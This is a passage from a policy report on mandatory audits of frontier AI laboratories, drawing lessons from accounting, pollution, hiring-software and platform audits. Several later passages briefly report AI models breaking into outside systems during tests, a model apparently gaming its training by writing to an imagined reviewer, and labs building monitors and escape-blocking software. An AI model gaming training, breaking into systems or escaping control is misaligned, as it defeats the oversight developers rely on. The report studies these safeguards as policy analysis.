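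Rules on independence further reduce the supply of auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that many experts own shares in frontier companies, and that former employees of private companies can't easily sell theirs at short notice. They propose barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but letting other team members take part if they disclose their holdings.

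Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. A firm that kept to 10% would need at least ten clients, which may be more than the number of companies that have to buy a frontier audit. The firm could reach ten by also working for other AI companies, or regulators could allow a higher limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as part-time auditors, which would increase the supply faster than waiting for new firms to grow.

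Fear of liability may also keep auditors away from the riskiest models, since a firm that earns $5 million from an audit could be sued over damage worth hundreds of times as much. Brundage and colleagues want limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

Demand for audits will probably grow. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The need for annual audits will rise more slowly than the number of models, because the law applies the requirement to each company and one company may own many of the models. Testing each model separately would strain the supply of specialists much more.

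### Paying for the same audit twice

If several governments require separate audits, companies pay more and auditors spend scarce time repeating work. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes a Virginia law that required a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for auditors. The recommendation could lead to a bill in early 2027. An audit firm might then need a Virginia licence and a California registration before it could work for a developer that also has to meet the Illinois requirement.

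The cost of duplication depends on how much evidence the audits can share. Suppose again that one audit costs $5 million, and that 70% of that pays for collecting evidence any state would accept. Three separate audits would cost $15 million, while one audit with two additional reports would cost $8 million, because each additional report would add only the remaining 30%, or $1.5 million.

Levi and colleagues advise developers to work out before 2028 how to combine their compliance programmes for Illinois, California and New York. Combining them should work well for interviews, safety records and test logs, but less well if each state insists on its own standards. The EU would be harder to include, since the Commission can run its own evaluation whatever an American auditor has found.

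### Do fixed costs favour large companies?

Some audit costs are about the same for small and large companies. A company has to negotiate with an auditor, set up secure access and involve its lawyers whether it has one model or ten. Homewood and colleagues therefore warn that reviews may be too expensive for smaller AI companies with limited budgets and few managers.

The usual reply is that the laws exempt small companies. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the heaviest duties in Illinois will fall on only a handful of companies. Cheaper computing could bring more developers over the 10^26 threshold, but they would face those duties only if they also met the $500 million revenue test.

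The exemption protects start-ups, but the burden is still unequal among the companies that aren't exempt. In the worked example, the audit costs the developer at the threshold 130 times as large a share of its revenue as it costs the very large one. One per cent of revenue would be a minor expense for most companies of that size, but more serious for one already losing money. It seems unlikely to keep a serious competitor out of a business where the chips alone can cost billions.

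The FRONTIER Act would cover companies with much lower revenue, but only if they also spend heavily on AI development. A company that barely met the Act's spending threshold would spend about $333 million a year, and a $5 million audit would add 1.5% to that.

The argument about fixed costs is stronger against rules that cover ordinary businesses, because few of them could spread the cost over billions in revenue. California's economists assumed that between 13,082 and 52,326 companies would have to do the privacy risk assessments in Rinehart's comparison. They estimated a first-year cost of $6,768 per company, and Rinehart calculates $17,760 for a company that hired consultants.

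OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, which suggests that neither thought the audit would cost it much, especially as Anthropic had already promised to pay for a limited one. A critic could argue that they expected the law to hurt smaller rivals, but it exempts the smallest ones, and many of their other rivals, such as Google and Meta, can afford an audit at least as easily.

Lawmakers could reduce the burden on developers near the threshold by paying part of their audit costs from a levy on all covered developers, set in proportion to revenue. Letting developers near the threshold buy a shallower audit instead would be a mistake if their models were just as dangerous as those of larger companies.

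## What earlier audit mandates changed: accounting, pollution, hiring software and online platforms

No AI laboratory has yet completed a compulsory frontier audit, so the best evidence on what such audits do comes from other industries. Governments already require outside audits of company accounts, factory pollution, hiring software and online platforms. Only pollution audits have been tested in a large randomised trial, in the Indian state of Gujarat. The evidence on accounting and hiring software audits comes from surveys and comparisons between companies, while for platforms there is little more than the audit reports.

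### Accounting after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million over several years. It had kept debts off its books by placing them in partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million from consulting and other services, so it risked losing both if it had a dispute with Enron. Andersen's staff also shredded Enron documents while the company was coming under investigation.

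The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and set up a board to inspect the auditors. Under section 404, managers must report every year on whether the company's financial controls work. One such control is a rule that the employee who approves a payment can't also record it. At larger listed companies, the outside auditor must give a separate opinion on the controls. The Illinois AI audit will also cover a company's internal controls.

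The early costs were far higher than officials had expected. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had estimated that the managers' report would cost the average company $91,000 a year. Financial Executives International, an association of finance chiefs, surveyed 217 companies in early 2005 and found an average first-year cost of $4.36 million for the whole of section 404. The association's members wanted these costs reduced. The companies surveyed were large, with average revenue of about $5 billion, so the cost was less than 0.1% of revenue. About $1.3 million went to the auditor, and the rest paid for the companies' own staff and for outside consultants and software.

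By 2007 the average cost in the association's survey had fallen to $1.7 million, though the survey covered a different set of companies. Most of them had finished the initial work of documenting their controls, and the new oversight board had told auditors to concentrate on the controls most likely to let a serious error through. The SEC's own survey, published in 2009, found a smaller drop, from $2.87 million before the board's change to $2.33 million after it.

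The evidence on the quality of company accounts is mixed but mostly favourable. Ashbaugh-Skaife, Collins and colleagues found in 2008 that companies whose auditors had confirmed the repair of a weak control produced more reliable earnings figures than companies that had made no repair. However, well-run companies may have been quicker to make repairs. Peter Iliev addressed this problem in 2010 by using the law's size limit, which let companies with publicly held shares worth less than $75 million delay compliance. Companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but compliance was costly and on balance reduced the market value of small companies.

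Auditors also missed many weak controls. Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts and whose controls had been weak at the time of the original accounts. Only a minority had reported the weakness then.

Some companies changed their behaviour to avoid the rule. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman found in 2009 that small companies with a reason to stay below the $75 million limit invested less and paid out more cash to shareholders. Leuz, Triantis and Wang linked the Act to a sharp rise in the number of companies that withdrew from SEC registration and stopped publishing full accounts.

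Congress still lets companies choose and pay their auditors. It declined a request from three former SEC chairmen to make companies change auditors regularly, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The researchers knew of no reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives, so they designed and tested one.

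### The pollution trial in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits in three different seasons, measures pollution in the plant's air and waste water, and reports to the state pollution board. The rules looked strict because the board certified audit teams every two years, audit firms could keep a client for no more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certificate.

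The reports were close to worthless. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution board on a two-year trial covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 of these plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes together:

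- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

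Near the end of the trial, the engineers also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the auditors' honesty between the two groups.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | about 29% | about 5% |

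"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in this range, because it passes without looking suspiciously low. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles, while the engineers found that 59% did.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when they worked under the new one. Better auditors signing up for the trial therefore can't explain the drop.

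Honest reporting also led plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the high readings were genuine, because those plants had long records of violations.

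The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because an honest audit was unlikely to bring severe penalties on a plant only slightly over the limit. When the board's own inspectors found a plant at up to 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of the board's responses were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's utilities. When they found a plant above ten times the limit, more than 70% were.

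The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them. There is some separate evidence that the accuracy bonus mattered, since reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Duflo and colleagues doubt that the changes would work well alone. Auditors could simply pocket a higher fee if there were no back-checks, and back-checks without assignment would still leave lenient auditors with more clients.

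They put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call these figures far from definitive. The trial also lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have begun colluding with the auditors later. During the trial, about 30% of the plants in the new system filed no audit report each year, much the same as under the old one.

### Hiring software in New York City

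In July 2023, New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test them every year. The employer must post the results online and tell applicants that it uses the tools.

The auditor mainly calculates an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employers and courts often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, and employers don't have to act on a bad result, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out. The city's rules also leave the auditor to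 decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024).

A few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. By early November 2024, at least 116 audits had become public across the city, still very few for a city of its size.

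Some employers with no audit online may have been complying with the law. It covers an employer only if the employer relies entirely on the tool's score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it override human judgement. Suppose two banks use the same program to score job applications. A bank that counts the score as 60% of its decision needs an audit, while one that counts the score as 30% and an interview as 70% doesn't. Each bank decides for itself whether the law applies, and an outsider can't see how it weighs the score. An employer with no audit online might also have no such tool, or might have posted the audit somewhere the students didn't look.

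When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 answered, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City because of the law. The law changed that employer's conduct, though the tools themselves may be no fairer than before.

The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Their lawyers may have been right to advise this, because the fine for not posting an audit can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help applicants win a much larger discrimination case. In December 2025, New York State wrote into its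 law that applicants can sue over a discriminatory effect even if the employer intended none, which makes it riskier both to publish a bad result and to use a tool without testing it.

Enforcement did little to change this calculation. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city officials found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same set. When the staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises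 Improvements*.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but refused to set up a process for finding violations proactively or to find out why so few people complained. Applicants rarely know that software has scored them, so the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying.

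The city may be changing its approach. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget and an interest in automated decisions, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. Whatever he does, nobody will be able to tell whether the law reduced discrimination in its first years, because there is no record of which employers used the tools or how biased the tools without published audits were.

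### Online platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act is much clearer about who needs an audit. The European Commission names each platform and search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must then pay for an independent audit at least once a year. This applies even to Wikipedia, which is run by a non-profit. Platforms choose their own auditors, but they may not hire one that has sold them other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, or keep the same one for more than ten years in a row.

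The first audit reports, many of them by large accounting firms, became public in late November 2024. They covered dozens of separate duties, from handling complaints about illegal content to assessing the risks a service poses to elections or children. Most services passed most of the checks, but many received a negative overall opinion because failing a single duty is enough under the Commission's rules. Auditors gave no opinion on some duties that the Commission was already investigating, although these were the ones the public most needed assessed.

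The Act requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against serious risks. In 2023, before the audits began, accounting firms warned the Commission that they had no agreed way to test whether platforms had done so. Without a common standard, auditors often relied on definitions and benchmarks that the platform had written. A platform could define a prompt response to a complaint as one within seven days, and the auditor would then check whether it met that deadline. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) similarly argues that American and European laws often leave vague what it means to "audit" an AI system.

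Platforms responded to the audits, at least on paper. A company that gets less than a fully positive opinion has a month to explain what it will change, or why it won't. Many of the promised changes were to procedures, public notices and record-keeping. Some of these probably helped users, but the companies reported the changes themselves, and no comparison group shows what the platforms would have done without the audits. The next year's auditor can check whether the companies kept their promises.

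In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, charging X €120 million over its advertising records, its blue check marks and researchers' access to data. The audits did not contribute to the fine. The investigation began in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out.

### What carries over to AI laboratories

Of the four mandates, the reformed pollution audits in Gujarat offer the strongest evidence of changed conduct. An outsider could measure the result, somebody checked the auditor's work, and the worst polluters had reason to fear an honest report. Audits of AI laboratories could soon meet some of these conditions, but not all of them.

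Back-checks would work for some AI tests. If an auditor reports that a model gave dangerous help with 2% of 1,000 fixed requests, a second evaluator could check the figure by putting the same requests to the same version, provided the company had kept a copy of that version and its settings. A back-check is much less useful for an opinion on whether the head of safety has enough authority, since two honest auditors could talk to the same staff and disagree. An AI audit includes many such opinions, so a bonus for accuracy would be hard to design and might lead auditors to focus on whatever is easiest to count.

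Paying auditors from a central fund should also work well for AI. A regulator could collect a levy from developers and pay auditors a fixed fee high enough for thorough work. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research into ways of making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

Random assignment of auditors, which California may consider for AI, is harder to copy. The Gujarat trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year. If only three firms could competently audit a frontier laboratory, a yearly draw would give a laboratory the same auditor about one year in three, and a firm that was harsh on one laboratory might soon hope for work from another. Yearly draws would also waste effort, because an auditor may need months to understand a laboratory's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest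 assignments of more than a year where auditors must learn a client's business, which seems sensible for AI. A reputation for honesty may matter more to an auditor in a market this small, but the big accounting firms also had reputations to protect before Enron.

The Gujarat results suggest that small fines do little to change behavior. Plants just over the limit carried on much as before, presumably because they expected no serious penalty. Leading laboratories have similarly little to fear under the Illinois law, unless customers or insurers also react to a bad report. The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties would be more likely to affect what laboratories do.

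The AI laws avoid New York City's worst mistake by basing the audit duty on training compute and money. A laboratory can't escape an audit by saying its model gets only 30% of the weight in a decision. Staying small to avoid the rule, as some companies did after Sarbanes-Oxley, also makes less sense for a laboratory that needs revenue to pay for its chips. But like the employers in New York, a laboratory may still prefer not to look for problems that could hurt it in court.

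The closest parallel between AI audits and the earlier ones is the lack of standards. An Illinois auditor in 2028 will probably measure a company largely against the company's own benchmarks, as the platform auditors did. Standards can improve, as they did in accounting, where the oversight board rewrote its audit standard within five years of Sarbanes-Oxley and costs fell. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a non-profit that could write standards, subject to government approval, and disqualify bad auditors. Illinois requires the audits but doesn't create such a body.

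## Do audits raise spending on safety?

In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants cleaned up when an honest report could get them shut down. An AI laboratory that could save money by leaving out a safeguard faces a similar calculation. If it cares only about money, it will pay for the safeguard when

d × L > S

where S is what the laboratory saves by omitting the safeguard, d the chance that the auditor finds the omission, and L the loss that follows if the auditor does.

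Suppose d is 0.5 and the only loss is Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million. The expected loss is then $500,000, which justifies spending up to that much on safeguards. At AVERI's budget per person, that would pay for about one employee for a year.

Even this overstates what the audit adds, because some omissions would come to light anyway, through a whistleblower or an accident. If the chance of discovery is 0.2 without an audit and 0.5 with one, the audit adds only 0.3 × L, or $300,000. Laboratories also fund many safeguards for their own reasons, such as keeping a product from failing, so an audit can raise spending only on safeguards they would otherwise skip.

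### What a bad report could cost

A fine may be the smallest part of L. OpenAI had forecast revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, according to Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*, a Macedonian news report that relays Bloomberg. The table uses illustrative assumptions to show what other losses might add to L for a developer of that size.

| Loss | Assumption | Amount added to L | Safeguards supported at d = 0.5 |
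|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Illinois maximum, first violation | $1 million | $0.5 million |
| Lost sales | Customers worth 1% of revenue leave for a year | $350 million | $175 million |
| Liability | The report raises the chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit by 5 percentage points | $50 million | $25 million |
| Barred release | The developer must wait 45 days to sell a model that would add 10% to revenue | $432 million | $216 million |

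Together, these losses would justify spending about $416 million on safeguards, more than 800 times as much as the fine alone would justify. The true figure would be lower, because some of the lost revenue would not have been profit.

Few omissions would cause all four losses. Illinois can't bar a release, and the FRONTIER Act would allow a 45-day order only if a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Customers will leave only if they learn of the problem, and the report they see will be redacted. Investors may pay closer attention than customers. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public. Denar.mk reports that OpenAI's latest fundraising valued it at $1.25 trillion, so a 0.1% fall would cost its owners $1.25 billion.

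S can also be very large, because some of the most important safeguards consist of delaying a release. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model by "a certain number of weeks" after the Hugging Face attack, partly to make sure it was safe. If the developer in the table waited two weeks to release its new model, it would postpone or lose $134 million in revenue, far more than any fine in Illinois could justify.

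The chance of detection, d, matters as much as the size of the loss. If the company never promised the safeguard, a compliance auditor has no omission to report, so d is close to zero. Auditors can also miss problems. Anthropic's models got into outside computer systems during security tests in 2026, and in September the company admitted that its own pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". (Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.) Anthropic's staff had far better access than an outside auditor would get in a few weeks. Lowering d from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the threatened loss needed to justify a $10 million safeguard from $20 million to $200 million.

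### When model developers and their customers share the work

Many people use AI through a company that has adapted someone else's model, such as a travel agency with a chatbot. The model's developer and the agency can both make the chatbot safer, but each may hope the other will pay for it. Two papers use game theory to study how regulation affects this arrangement. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, found that a low safety standard that applies only to the company adapting the model can make the final product less safe. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found no such effect.

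| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| Players | A regulator, a developer of a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts it | A model provider and at least two competing firms that use its model |
| Order of moves | The regulator sets minimum safety levels; the companies agree how to share revenue; the developer invests; the specialist invests | The provider invests in safety; each firm bargains over its fee; each firm adds its own safety work; the firms compete for customers |
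| Low minimum for the adapting companies only | Can reduce total safety | Changes nothing |
| Minimum for the developer or provider | Works best alongside a minimum for the specialist | Raises the provider's investment to the minimum, but may drive it out if too strict |

Laufer and colleagues' simplest example illustrates the backfiring result. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two companies split the revenue equally, each adds 0.25, because adding more would raise its costs by more than its half of the extra revenue. Total safety is then 0.5, and each company's profit is 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

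Now the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will supply the whole 0.49 rather than abandon the product. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to 0.0049, and the product is slightly less safe than it was without the rule. A weaker standard can do more harm; with the same equal split, a minimum of 0.38 would cut safety by 24%. A minimum of 0.5 or more can't make the product less safe than it would be without the rule.

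Laufer and colleagues also found that safety minimums for both companies can leave everyone better off. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. The companies couldn't rely on a private promise instead, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25. This is a good argument for regulating frontier developers directly, as the American audit laws do. It is also a reason to be wary of laws that set easy standards for hospitals or employers and none for the model's developer.

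In Tsoy's main model, accidents cost the firms money but don't directly cost the provider anything. The provider gains from safety only by charging more for a safer model. Since bargaining gives it only part of the benefit, it may invest too little. An audited minimum corrects this by raising the provider's investment to the required level, but no further.

But the provider's extra spending doesn't always make the product safer. Suppose each firm wants its chatbot to reach a safety level of 100. If the provider's work contributes 20, the firm adds 80. If an audit law raises the provider's contribution to 60, the firm adds only 40 and the total stays at 100. The total rises only if the law requires more than 100 from the provider. A minimum below 100 can still save money, because the provider's work benefits every firm at once. A very strict minimum could cost the provider so much that it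 leaves the market.

Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The most important difference is how the downstream company behaves without a rule. In Laufer and colleagues' example, it adds the same 0.25 however little the developer has done. A minimum makes the downstream company fill a gap it would otherwise have left, so the developer can safely do less. In Tsoy's model, the downstream company fills the gap even without a minimum, because accidents reduce its own profits, so a low minimum gives the developer no new reason to cut back.

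Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk and studies lesser faults, such as toxic language and bad advice, that more training data can reduce. A travel agency, for example, can probably train its chatbot to stop giving bad legal advice, but it has little hope of removing a model's tendency to break into other companies' servers. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement, and Laufer and colleagues assume strict penalties. In the terms used above, both papers assume that d × L is greater than S, so neither shows whether a real audit, with small fines and missed faults, would make a laboratory spend more on safety.

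### Could audits take effort away from safety?

An audit can take time away from a laboratory's safety work. If a laboratory has 100 safety staff and the audit takes 5% of their time, the laboratory loses five person-years of safety work each year. The audit increases safety work overall only if it prompts more than five person-years of additional work annually. The laboratory could hire replacements, but it would be competing with auditors for the same few specialists.

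Staff may also neglect useful work that no auditor will check. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews can become box-ticking exercises when commitments are vague. Precise commitments, however, cover only dangers that someone foresaw. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026, staff noticed a model in training writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to game its training, so they undid three days of it. A framework is unlikely to list such a warning sign, and a team rushing to finish its promised tests before an audit might not have looked into it.

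Audits can also affect what a company writes in its framework. Homewood and colleagues want companies to stop saying that they "may" do things such as consult outside experts, and to specify the conditions under which they will. But a company that is penalized for breaking its commitments has a reason to keep the word "may". If an audit then finds that the company complied with a weak framework, the result could reassure the board and make it easier to refuse the safety team more money.

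An auditor can give a safety team support that the company's managers can't easily ignore. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields which found that employees perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior management. If a head of safety has asked for more computing power and been turned down, the board may first learn of the refusal from an auditor's report. Published results may also reassure a company that its rivals are spending on safety, so it has less to fear from doing the same.

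This only works if staff speak freely. Homewood and colleagues note that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation or have money at stake in the company's success. The financial motive will matter more as laboratories prepare to sell shares. Private interviews and strong whistleblower protections would help.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and argued that people should look beyond specific rules and laws to the laboratories' culture. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and argues that rules can't work without a strong safety culture, because people determined to game them will find a way. That argument is a good reason to doubt audits that consist mainly of paperwork, but a weaker objection to audits that include interviews, since an auditor who had talked to Robinson before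 he resigned could have told the board about his concerns.

### What is known about safety spending

No leading laboratory appears to publish an audited total for its safety spending. Anthropic filed a draft share prospectus in June 2026, but Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that the filing was confidential, so it gave the public no figure. Any total would depend on what the company counted. Security staff, for example, could count as safety spending because they protect the model weights from thieves, or as an ordinary business expense because they protect the company's profits.

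The best-known promise to spend on safety came in July 2023, when OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, OpenAI disbanded the team, which by then had about 25 members. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to that share, according to six people familiar with its work, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Tech Brew, citing a 2026 New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI has since described the pledge as a commitment to AI safety in general, a broader definition that would be easier to meet.

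One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the final year. It also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total compute later grew tenfold, 5% of the 2023 amount would be 0.5% of the new total. An auditor could have found that the team was short of chips, but might not have been able to tell whether OpenAI had broken its promise.

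The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, has proposed minimum shares of compute for safety research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models whether a laboratory should take the extra compute from its customers or from research that makes its models more capable. In one scenario, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. Also taking compute from capability research lowers that chance by at most one more percentage point under the best rule tested. These figures depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, so they don't establish what share a regulator should require. But a legal minimum would be much easier to audit than OpenAI's pledge if it specified the year, the total and the kinds of work that count.

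More recent disclosures cover only parts of the budget. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. If the monitored work made up a tenth of the company's total compute, monitoring would add 2% to that total. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

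Anthropic disclosed that it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring of 2026. At AVERI's budget per person, 150 people would cost about $17 million for three months, and Anthropic's engineers probably cost more. That is at least 17 times the maximum fine for a first violation in Illinois. Some of the reliability work, however, may have had little to do with catastrophic risk.

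### What changed after the summer's incidents

The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three test incidents became known in July 2026, and Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident with an Anthropic model in early August. Both companies then made large changes, but some of their safety work had begun earlier.

| | Before the July attack | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Moved engineers to security from April; stopped changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month to repair them | Paused outside cyber tests and riskier training tasks; built software that blocks escape attempts; widened its monitoring |
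| OpenAI | Monitored its coding agents and largest reinforcement learning runs, but not every run that used tools | Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks; put its largest planned run on hold; isolated its research systems more strictly; widened its monitoring |

By November, OpenAI had gone further and was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also describes new safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and frontier training without live internet access. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months.

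These changes show that laboratories can redirect a lot of money and staff within weeks when they see a reason to. They are poor evidence about the effect of audits, because no law had required an audit of either company. The attack revealed the problem, so the companies were reacting to an incident rather than to the chance that an auditor would find a weakness. Outsiders investigated afterwards, but OpenAI had begun its pauses before METR published its findings in late August.

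The July attack also cannot explain Anthropic's biggest known transfer of staff to security, which began in early April, more than three months earlier. Anthropic says it made the move because of the growing abilities of its Mythos model, its own heavy use of AI agents and the pace at which it was adding infrastructure. Someone who compared its security staffing in January and September would wrongly attribute the transfer to the July incidents.

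OpenAI attributes its changes to the attack and to early evidence that Astra might be capable of extremely dangerous cyberattacks. According to Fortune, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had an interest in presenting the changes as part of a plan, but the Astra evidence was a real and separate reason to act, so some of the same spending might have followed without the attack.

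Political pressure was growing at the same time. Members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, according to Rep. Lieu's office. Dey, writing for Reuters, reported that the Trump administration had finalised voluntary cybersecurity tests and that EU regulators were talking to both companies. The companies' announcements don't show how much each of these contributed. There is also no laboratory to use as a comparison, since every leading developer knew about the attack and faced much the same political pressure.

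Safety also depends on more than spending. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had switched off its production safeguards for the test that led to the attack, and that it believes they would have prevented it. OpenAI had already paid for those safeguards. A company can also spend more on safety while losing the people who know best how to use the money. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) lists four people who had led ethics or safety work at OpenAI and had recently left.

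Anthropic's account suggests that an outside auditor might help by rechecking a random sample of the warnings that human reviewers dismiss. When the company's automated monitors flagged faulty training tasks, reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use for longer. An audit of only Anthropic's own systems would have been less likely to prevent the July incidents, because those incidents took place in another company's test environment.

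Illinois could learn more by asking large developers for their safety spending in 2026 and 2027, broken down by staff, compute and type of work, before its audits begin in 2028. There would still be too few companies for a trial like the one in Gujarat, but an auditor could run a small trial inside a single laboratory by choosing half of its training tasks at random for review and later counting the faults staff had repaired in each half. This would show whether auditing gets more faults fixed, but not whether the laboratory cut other safety work to make the repairs.

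## Can audits earn public trust?

The public could trust a useless audit and doubt one that makes a laboratory safer. In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes trust, which people give, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of the person or institution they give it to. She thinks it is a mistake to aim for more trust in general, since a swindler's victims would have been better off with less. The aim should be well-placed trust, which means relying only on those who deserve it.

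By that standard, a good audit raises trust in a careful laboratory and lowers trust in a careless one, and an audit that raises trust in both has failed.

*The Audit Society* (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, describes how such failures happen. Power studied the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to places such as hospitals and universities. Auditors often checked an organisation's system of controls rather than the work itself, because controls leave records that an outsider can inspect. Organisations responded by producing more records, which could reassure everyone involved without improving anyone's control over the quality of the work.

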